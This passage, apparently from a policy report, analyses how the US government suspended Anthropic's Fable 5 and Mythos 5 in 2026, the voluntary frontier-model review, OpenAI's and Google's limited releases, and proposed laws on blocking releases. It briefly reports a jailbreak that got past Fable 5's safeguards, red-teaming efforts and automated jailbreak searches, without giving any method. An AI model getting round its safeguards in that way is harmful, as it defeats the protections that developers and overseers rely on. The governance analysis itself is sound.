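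Fable 5 was the second stage. Anthropic designed it to bring many of Mythos's abilities to the public, and offered it to businesses and paying subscribers. Sureka explains in *Anthropic expands Mythos-class model access with Claude Fable 5* that Fable 5 sent high-risk requests, such as those about hacking or biology, to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 remained available only to the Glasswing partners.

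In the weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once. The government therefore had a chance to object before the launch, but no public record shows that it did. It had no licensing system it could use to block the launch, because Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed earlier that month, made government review voluntary.

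### From launch to restoration

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launched Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.; Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that night |
| 15 June | Anthropic's senior technical staff were due to meet officials at the Commerce Department |
| 26 June | Commerce let Mythos 5 return to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers |
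| 30 June | Commerce withdrew the controls, which allowed Fable 5 to return |

The more powerful model came back first, perhaps because a government that fears foreign spies can check a short list of organisations much more easily than it can check the public.

The partial return also moved the choice of partners from the company to the government. Anthropic had decided for itself to limit Mythos in April. Users saw much the same restricted release in June, but this time Anthropic needed the Commerce Department's permission. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes that permission as authorising release to "specific trusted partners".

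### A bar on foreigners

The order came as an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company that a particular export needs a licence without first writing a general rule. Mayer Brown calls this use of export controls on AI models and access to them unprecedented.

The letter relied on two legal provisions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations concerns technology that foreign military intelligence services might use.

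The government's letter required a licence before Anthropic exported or transferred the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that this was not an order for a general shutdown. The requirement included "deemed exports", a doctrine under which giving a foreigner access to controlled technology counts as an export even if both people are in the United States. Anthropic's own foreign employees also lost access.

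Americans in the United States could still lawfully use Fable 5, but Anthropic had to be able to identify them as American, and an email address and a payment card don't reveal citizenship. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time Anthropic had to comply at roughly 90 minutes, far too little to build a system for checking passports. Even if a check stopped 99.9% of foreign users, 10,000 would get through if ten million tried to log in, and giving each of them access would be an unlicensed export.

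The letter formally created an approval stage, because Anthropic could apply for a licence, but in practice it was a suspension "until further notice".

The Commerce Department also acted without consulting other agencies. On 18 June, members of Congress asked whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process in the export control statute (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one. Kessler was defending his own department's action, but if he is right about the law, a single department can withdraw a frontier model from public use in an evening.

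### What the jailbreak could do

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in his letter to Amodei that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters (2026). He gave no evidence that the restrictions were necessary. RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) relays reports that the order came after Amazon warned the administration about a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5. Anthropic understood the concern to be a way around Fable 5's safeguards. These could well be the same jailbreak, since anyone who got past those safeguards would have many of Mythos's abilities.

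Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud computing backer. If the reports are right, it helped stop the release by passing information to a body with the power to act on it, without having to refuse anything itself. This kind of influence does not clearly fit in a table of formal and de facto vetoes.

Anthropic replied that it had watched a demonstration of the technique, which found only a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also argued that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so one narrow jailbreak shouldn't be a reason to recall a product. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and told reporters he had found no risk that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't also pose.

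Anthropic's defence is probably the better argument on the public evidence, and the government hasn't published a technical case that outsiders could check. But a demonstration shows only what someone has done with a technique so far, and officials may have worried about what an intelligence service could do with it next. The defence is also a marginal-risk argument, a kind that is subject to extra scrutiny under Anthropic's own policy. If the policy had covered hacking and Anthropic had relied mainly on this argument to approve Fable 5, the board and the Trust would have had to agree.

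In a passage quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic wrote that government officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected that this order met none of those conditions.

### Did the feud matter?

The government and Anthropic were already in a dispute when the letter arrived. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war. Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic had sued. Two days after the export order, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, boasted that his department had kicked Anthropic "out of our building—forever" and said that every passing day proved it right, according to Fortune (2026).

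Several facts suggest that hostility toward Anthropic doesn't fully explain the order. Hegseth was plainly pleased, but his department didn't issue it. The Commerce Department lifted the controls within three weeks, while the lawsuit was still going on, and Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" on the government's concerns. The administration also asked OpenAI, with which it had a better relationship, to limit its next model.

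However, OpenAI received a request before its release, while Anthropic received an order on a Friday evening after its own release and had an hour and a half to comply. Timing explains part of the difference, since Fable 5 was already public when the reported warning arrived. Hostility could still explain why officials didn't first call Anthropic and give it a few days to fix the problem, but without the government's internal records, outsiders can't tell whether it does.

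### Before a launch and after it

Refusing a model before release and suspending it afterwards both keep it from the same people, but a suspension also disrupts customers who have started using it. If the government had refused Fable 5 on 8 June, Anthropic would have lost sales and customers would have kept using what they had. By 12 June, people had begun to use the model, and they lost access overnight. Fable 5 was offline for 18 days, less than the 30 days a voluntary review under the executive order could take, so the suspension differed from a refusal mainly in the disruption it caused.

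Suspending models after release can still take away less access than reviewing every model beforehand. Suppose ten models come out in a year. If the government reviews each for 30 days before release, the public loses 300 model-days of access. If it allows all ten releases and later suspends one for 18 days, the public loses 18. But a dangerous model stays available until somebody notices the danger, which took about three days for Fable 5, and a suspension can't undo harm done in the meantime.

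Even a longer review might not have caught this jailbreak. If one person in 100,000 would find a particular technique, and people search independently, a thousand testers would have about a 1% chance of finding it, while a million users would almost certainly find it. As with Cruise's robotaxi, some faults are discovered only after launch, so a government that wants to control dangerous models needs a way to suspend them.

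Suspension also shifts the burden of persuasion from the government to the developer. On 11 June, the government needed a reason to interfere with a lawful product. From the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had to persuade the Commerce Department to lift the suspension, and its technical staff went to Washington to do so. Waymo is in a similar position with California's freeways, but the state's DMV told it what it must demonstrate, whereas Anthropic had to work out from conversations with officials what would satisfy them.

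The government withdrew the controls but can still reimpose them. The suspension didn't end the product line, since Anthropic's *Announcements* lists the launch of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. But developers that fear another sudden suspension have a good reason to ask the Commerce Department before launching. This gives the department the kind of de facto veto that the EU's AI Office could gain from the power to recall models.

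### The six-part count

The count treats the release to partners as the start of the pilot and the public launch of Fable 5 as the widening.

| Part of the six-part count | Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models |
|---|---|
| Approvals to start | 2: Anthropic's chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Approvals to widen or release | 2: the same two. 2 more if the case rests heavily on marginal risk: board, Long-Term Benefit Trust. From 12 to 30 June 2026, 1 more: Commerce Department (export licence) |
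| Who can stop it | Formal: chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board, Commerce Department; the Trust where its approval is necessary, and otherwise only by changing the board. De facto: Commerce Department, before a launch |
| Deadline and silence rule | Inside Anthropic: no deadline, and no release without a decision. Export licence: required "until further notice"; silence means no access for foreigners |
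| Appeal | Inside Anthropic: none in the policy, though the board can overrule the chief executive. Against the order: no formal appeal known; Anthropic negotiated |
| Outcome | Mythos Preview limited to partners from April 2026; Fable 5 public on 9 June; both 5-series models offline from 12 June; Mythos 5 partly restored on 26 June; controls withdrawn on 30 June |

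## The US government's review of frontier models and the release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June 2026, two weeks after Anthropic took Fable 5 offline, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers because the US government had asked it to limit the release. No law required OpenAI to agree, and federal agencies were still designing the voluntary review of frontier models that President Trump had ordered. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public 13 days after the limited launch.

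### The review on paper

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave three cabinet members 60 days to design the review. They were the Treasury secretary, the secretary of war (acting through the director of the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the secretary of homeland security (acting through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency). They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's assistant for science and technology, and NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute.

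The order calls for a classified benchmarking process to measure models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models are above the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science assistant, CISA's director and others, none of whom has a vote.

The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building would be covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", the organisations that get it before everyone else. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

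Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to partners, although press accounts often describe them as a window before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage may last. If a developer used all 30 days and then ran a partner stage as long as GPT-5.6's, the public would get the model 43 days after the government did. The order also has no silence rule.

The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The government therefore gains no authority to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out. But the clause covers only that section of the order, and another provision preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce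 Department used one of those powers, export control, to suspend Fable 5.

Trump nearly signed a stricter version with a 90-day review window, but pulled the draft in May after complaints that it would hold back innovation, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions reports of an early draft that would have made the review mandatory. If a developer produced a new model every four months, full 90-day reviews would have kept its newest model from partners for three-quarters of the year, compared with a quarter of the year for 30-day reviews.

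The administration had opposed most AI regulation. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) attributes the administration's change of course largely to Anthropic's April announcement that it was limiting Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers. This may explain why the threshold concerns only hacking, which means it would not cover a model whose only dangerous ability was helping to design a biological weapon.

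The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that other gaps could arise if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that a government store of sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

### From the request to the release

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, of which Sol is the most capable. OpenAI showed the government its plans and the models' abilities before the launch. The push for a phased release came from talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which relays a report by The Information. That account doesn't mention the NSA, which has the main role under the order.

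On Wednesday 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff about the limit. O'Brien reported that Altman also spoke that day with the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. This was probably the call that The Information described, in which Lutnick warned OpenAI against going ahead without sign-off from more agencies. OpenAI had already shared its plan with senior officials by then. The company learned within days of the launch that it might need further approvals, and there was no published list showing how many.

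The preview began on 26 June. The public release followed on 9 July, after the government had "worked closely" with OpenAI, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The article doesn't name anyone who cleared the public release. An official may have approved it, or OpenAI may have gone ahead when nobody objected.

### The blog post and the memo

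OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company was starting, at the government's request, with partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Read literally, this means OpenAI chose the partners and told officials who they were.

Altman reportedly went further in an internal memo, writing that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during the preview and that he hoped for a broader release a couple of weeks later. The memo is public only through The Information's reporting, so outsiders can't check its context as they can with the blog post.

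However, Altman's public comments fit the memo better than the post. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*, he wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". That would be an odd complaint if officials had only received a list. O'Brien also reported that only customers the administration had approved could use Sol. Officials could probably refuse a customer, though no refusal is publicly known.

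Even 20 separate approvals would not have put the preview at much risk, because it could start without every customer. If officials approved each customer independently with probability 0.9, all 20 would be approved only 12% of the time, but on average 18 would be. Approving customers one by one therefore gave the government little extra power over whether OpenAI held a preview, but a lot over who got the model first.

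### Why OpenAI agreed

A voluntary process becomes a de facto veto when a developer expects refusing to cost more than waiting. Let $D$ be the cost of the delay, $S$ the cost of a suspension, and $q$ the increase in the chance of a suspension if the developer refuses. On these costs alone, the developer should agree if

$$qS > D.$$

The preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, and Fable 5 was offline for 18. If a day of suspension harms a company as much as a day of delay, agreeing to the delay is worthwhile only if refusing would raise the chance of an 18-day suspension by more than 72 percentage points. If a day of suspension does four times as much harm, because customers have started to rely on the model, the threshold falls to 18 percentage points. Altman also had to decide without knowing how long a suspension might last. On 24 June, Fable 5 had been offline for 12 days, and the government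 had given no date for its return.

OpenAI explained its decision in similar terms, calling the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". In other words, it expected to release the model widely sooner by agreeing. It had also filed confidentially for an initial public offering, which made this a bad time for a dispute with the Commerce Department.

Anthropic's experience had shown that a lack of objection from officials did not protect a developer. According to The Information, the authorities did not object when Anthropic told them it planned to release Fable 5. The order gives developers little protection in this situation because it creates no right that they could enforce in court.

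Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* anticipated part of this problem. It argued that the risk of national security scrutiny and the damage to a company's reputation from staying out could make participation nearly mandatory in practice.

OpenAI may have wanted a preview anyway. Its post also cites uncertainty about Sol's abilities as a reason for a phased release, and the company used the preview to learn whether its safeguards were blocking legitimate work. It probably would not have chosen to have officials approve the customers, because it objected to that arrangement on the day it began.

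### The case for a head start

The government's security case depends on what attackers could do with a model like Sol. On the ExploitBench hacking test, Sol performed about as well as Mythos Preview while producing roughly a third as much output. When OpenAI tested it on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack but did not build a complete attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol did not reach the company's Critical threshold, but conceded that benchmarks can't cover every way people might combine the model with other tools.

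The Straits Times reports that US officials want early access to models to identify threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before the models are widely available. Early access can also give defenders a head start, as with Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks access cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

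It's hard to tell how much 13 days with about 20 customers helped. If one of them made widely used software, it could fix its own products, and everyone who installed the update would benefit. A hospital outside the group would have to wait for its suppliers to release fixes. OpenAI hasn't named the customers, so outsiders can't judge whether they were the organisations best placed to protect others.

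The preview was also a weak test of whether attackers could defeat the safeguards, since trusted partners have little reason to try. OpenAI's own tests were probably more informative. It ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, and hired outside experts to attack the model.

### Should officials pick the customers?

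OpenAI objected much more to the selection of customers than to the testing. It wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, foreign partners and the cyber defenders it is meant to help.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who could use the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Trahan co-wrote a bipartisan bill to regulate AI, so she was objecting to how the government used this power, not to regulation in general.

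Officials could also use the choice of partners to punish companies. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the provision could "open the door to potential weaponization" against firms in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reports. Without published criteria, a customer that officials rejected for political reasons would have difficulty proving it.

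There is a reasonable argument for giving officials some say in choosing customers. They may know that an applicant is a front for a foreign intelligence service, which a software company is unlikely to discover. A developer choosing alone might also favour its biggest customers over those with the most to protect. But officials could address both problems by objecting to particular customers and suggesting others, without having to approve every one.

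### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework had been ready by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official confirmed that the framework was complete but gave no details of its contents. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also reported the confirmation.

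The next day, government staff went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three people familiar with the discussions who said the White House didn't plan to publish the framework and would share the details only with participating companies.

The order classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold, but not the framework. Keeping the tests secret is reasonable, because a developer that knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. This doesn't justify withholding the procedure, such as which agencies must agree and how long they have to answer. After the confusion over sign-offs in June, a developer would most want to know those details.

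Companies that haven't seen the framework are at a disadvantage. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* notes that they could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. Forlini reports that some smaller companies attended the August meeting, but Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers were largely left out of the discussions. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

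The White House framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner's unanswered questions include which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The Next Web objects that companies can't publicly evaluate or challenge a review based on classified benchmarks and undisclosed thresholds.

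The government's test results have also become harder to find. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carry out the order. The article also describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models. Such a dispute could explain why OpenAI heard from two offices and then from Lutnick, though nobody has publicly confirmed the connection.

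More information may emerge early in 2027. A "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord is a separate set of voluntary promises that six companies signed in September.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google appears to have decided on its own to limit first access to Gemini 4 Argon. It announced the model on 30 September and offered it first to selected cyber defenders (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach" (BOL News, *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*).

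Google also decides who can join the programme through which it released the model. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, organisations must apply through their Google Cloud account team. Google then checks their security history and ethical record, and forbids them to share or resell access.

Axadle's *Google Restricts Access to New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* reports that the government saw Argon early. BOL News adds that Google was taking part in a voluntary US process for access before release. That process was probably the framework, although neither article identifies it or reports that the NSA designated Argon a covered model. Neither mentions a government request to limit the launch, but there could have been a private one, since the public learned of the request over GPT-5.6 only from OpenAI and a leaked memo.

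On 13 October, Google opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Consumers had to be paying subscribers, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

Argon's limited stage lasted 13 days, the same as GPT-5.6's. Two launches are too few to show how long developers would wait without government pressure, but the match suggests OpenAI's wait wasn't unusually long for a model of this kind. GPT-6 Astra's limited stage lasted only about a day for ordinary work, even though OpenAI rated Astra Critical and Sol below that level.

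It is less clear which other models have gone through the framework. Google gave the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, but announced this on 21 July, before the framework was finished. OpenAI planned to involve government agencies in testing Astra, which could have happened inside or outside the framework.

### The six-part count

The count is based on the pilot starting with the preview and on reports that officials approved the customers. If officials only received a list of customers, the number in the first row falls to one.

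| Part of the six-part count | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Approvals to start | At least 2: OpenAI's leadership, US government (about 20 customers, reportedly one by one; number of agencies unknown) |
| Approvals to widen or release | 1: OpenAI's leadership. Possibly 1 more: US government |
| Who can stop it | Formal: OpenAI's leadership, its board and Safety and Security Committee, Commerce Department (export controls). De facto: Office of the National Cyber Director, Office of Science and Technology Policy, Commerce Department before a launch |
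| Deadline and silence rule | None known for the June review. The order allows up to 30 days' access before release to partners and has no silence rule |
| Appeal | None known; the order creates no enforceable right |
| Outcome | Limited preview from 26 June 2026; public release on 9 July |

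## Proposals to let an outside body block a release

In June 2026, US officials used an export rule to stop one frontier model, and another was delayed at their request. No statute defined when they could do either. By December, members of Congress and Anthropic had drafted laws to define this, while the White House was relying on companies to hire auditors.

### Auditors who can't say no

Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Crowell & Moring describes its four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, a company team that keeps those controls working, an external auditor who assesses them, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor. None of these layers lets an outsider hold back a model. The accord is voluntary and suggests only that turning its steps into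 law may make sense "over time".

At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Auditors could therefore start work a month before the standards exist. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which is legally risky because plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

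States have gone further in making audits compulsory. Illinois requires safety audits, and in October California enacted laws creating a process for validating AI auditors. An unfavorable audit can embarrass a company or give a regulator evidence, but an audit requirement doesn't by itself stop a launch.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a laboratory with access like an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to them in September. The evaluators could spot a problem while a model is still in training, long before an auditor reads a report about it. But thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories haven't given the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Even with full access, an evaluator, like most employees, couldn't stop a launch.

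### The power to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce block a release. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, announced the bill on 23 July with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Anthropic then circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft on 16 October.

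Amodei argued on 10 June that the government should have a legal power to block dangerous deployments (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Two days later, the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined what such a law should contain.

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's October draft | Amodei's November essay |
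|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people | Unacceptable risk, or capabilities past a threshold without matching safeguards |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Government agency |
| What they need | Written finding; a preliminary one for a provisional order | Proof that satisfies the judge | Results of mandatory tests; the agency sets the thresholds |
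| Time limits | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one | Evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours | 60–90 days before a new model may help build its successors |
| Challenge | Hearing, then the courts | The case starts in court | "A defined administrative process" |
| Covers | Development, deployment and internal use | Release and use | Release, internal training and internal deployment |

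According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, but could skip both if the danger were too imminent for them. Every order would have to state its basis and what the developer must do to have it lifted. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal district court in Washington. The secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding.

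The letter that took Fable 5 offline gave Anthropic hardly any of this. It was also based on a jailbreak that, on the public evidence, comes nowhere near an imminent catastrophe, so the Act probably wouldn't have allowed the suspension. But if the department kept its export control power unchanged, the same secretary could still use it instead. Anthropic's draft tries to prevent this by barring any other agency or official from suspending a model, but a court might have to decide whether demanding an export licence counts as a suspension.

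### A judge before or after

The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary issue an order and defend it later. The model would be unavailable during the dispute, so a mistaken order could cost a developer 45 days of sales. Anthropic's draft requires the Commerce Department to persuade a judge first. The model would remain available in the meantime, so a slow court could leave a dangerous model in use, although federal judges can issue emergency orders within days or even hours when the evidence convinces them.

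Convincing a judge could be hard because the draft's test, as reported, gives a number for the harm but not for its probability. If a model had a 1% chance of enabling an attack that would kill 10,000 people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths, but a judge could reasonably find that no such attack was imminent.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, points out that the figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from California's AI laws. California's SB 53 uses them to define the catastrophic risks that a developer has to plan for. They are sensible thresholds for that purpose, because planning for an unlikely disaster takes little effort. They are much harder to meet when officials must prove the danger before acting. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that none of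 the year's AI safety incidents caused harm on that scale, though the test concerns the risk of future harm.

Anthropic replied that its draft does let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. He said it was more than other frontier laboratories had done but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

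### The dispute over licensing

Bullock worried most about the evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft, they would register with the Commerce Department and certify their own competence. A laboratory could pay its evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Bullock expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

A rule about fees can't prevent that, because an evaluator also wants to be hired again next year. Suppose five evaluators would pass an unsafe model 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the time. If the government assigned one at random, the model would pass 30% of the time. If the developer could choose and knew which evaluator was the most lenient, the model would pass 50% of the time.

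The FRONTIER Act would require "very large" developers to undergo continuing assessment by licensed "independent verification organizations", according to BillTrack50. "Large" developers would need a certificate that they comply with their chosen safety framework, and the issuer would have to show only basic competence (Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*).

In his essay, Amodei moved closer to the Act. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, he proposed tests by government agencies, organisations they license, or both. He also opposed using federal law to stop states from going further. The October draft would have overridden some state laws, but after the backlash Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

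Licensing each model is a separate idea. David Sacks attacked it in August as a "DMV for AI", predicting that models would wait in line for tests as drivers do at a motor vehicle office. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling the idea a repackaged "FDA for AI".

This objection doesn't work against the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, because a model could launch unless the secretary stepped in. It is stronger against Amodei's plan. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) describes his June version, in which models above a computing threshold would have to pass outside tests before release. A backlog at the tester would then delay the developer. A deadline would limit the delay, but the law would also need to say what happens if the tester misses it.

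### Other bills, and a gate without a gatekeeper

Senators are also drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, one of the drafters is Ted Cruz, the sponsor of the SANDBOX Act.

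The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it (Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026)). The requirement matters because a developer without that ability couldn't carry out an order to stop a model.

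Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders propose a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI, under which no official could approve a release (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*).

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal a few hours after Amodei's essay. They want flexible limits on how far AI may surpass people. To move up a tier, a company would have to prove that it had protected itself against that tier's risks, starting by showing that people can see and understand what the model is doing.

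UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI explains neither the government's role nor what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposed tiers are approval stages, but no one is assigned to give approval. OpenAI proposes to track a model's intelligence by perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts the next piece of text, but its chief scientist concedes that laboratories calculate this differently.

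### A named person and two clocks

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that organisations give away control of AI one delegation at a time, until nobody is able to refuse. They define control as an identifiable person's ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse it. That person must also have something to lose by not doing so. The paper doesn't count warning, auditing or publishing reports as control.

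One proposal combines three measures. A named person would be responsible for every consequential decision, and a written record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and what became of the objection. An outside supervisor would read the full record and have authority to stop the system. Developers would also publish two "clocks", showing how long a system takes to build and how long it takes to check.

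Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how many decisions changed after a challenge, which they consider more informative than the number of stops. Such a record would show whether someone at OpenAI persuaded the leadership not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

Timing how long a laboratory takes to build a model and how long its supervisor takes to check it would show when oversight is failing. A supervisor that needs 30 days to check a model can keep up with a laboratory that needs 120 days to build one. If AI cuts the building time to 20 days, the supervisor falls another ten days behind with each model.

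The paper proposes starting with publication alone, which a single laboratory could begin next week. Later, a contract would give an outside party the power to stop a system, and a law would make the arrangement permanent. To support this approach, the paper codes fifty older mechanisms, including the football referee and the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line, and finds that almost all began as a single rule applied at a single point. But the list includes only mechanisms that lasted, so it can't show how many similar first steps failed to develop further. It remains uncertain whether the accord's promises would become law "over time".

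The paper also presents rocket launches, where one "no-go" from any station holds the countdown, as a good model. If ten stations each independently refuse one safe launch in twenty by mistake, only about 60% of safe launches go ahead. Launch teams can often try again the next day, so a mistaken refusal does little harm, but it does more if a developer has to wait 90 days.

### The examiner in the bank

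Amodei compares AI oversight with banking, where examiners work alongside a bank's staff. Rosenbacke and colleagues make the same comparison using the history of bank supervision, which they say began by agreement among the banks before statute made it binding. That account fits Britain, where the Bank of England supervised banks informally until the Banking Act 1979. It fits the United States less well, because the national banking laws of the 1860s created federal examiners with legal powers from the start.

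The analogy is weakest on the source of the examiner's power. Authorities can take away the charter and deposit insurance a bank needs, but a frontier developer in the United States needs no licence to operate, so an evaluator it has invited in has nothing to withhold. Bank supervisors also enforce legal minimums, such as how much capital a bank must hold against its losses, while there is no equally accepted measure of how dangerous a model is.

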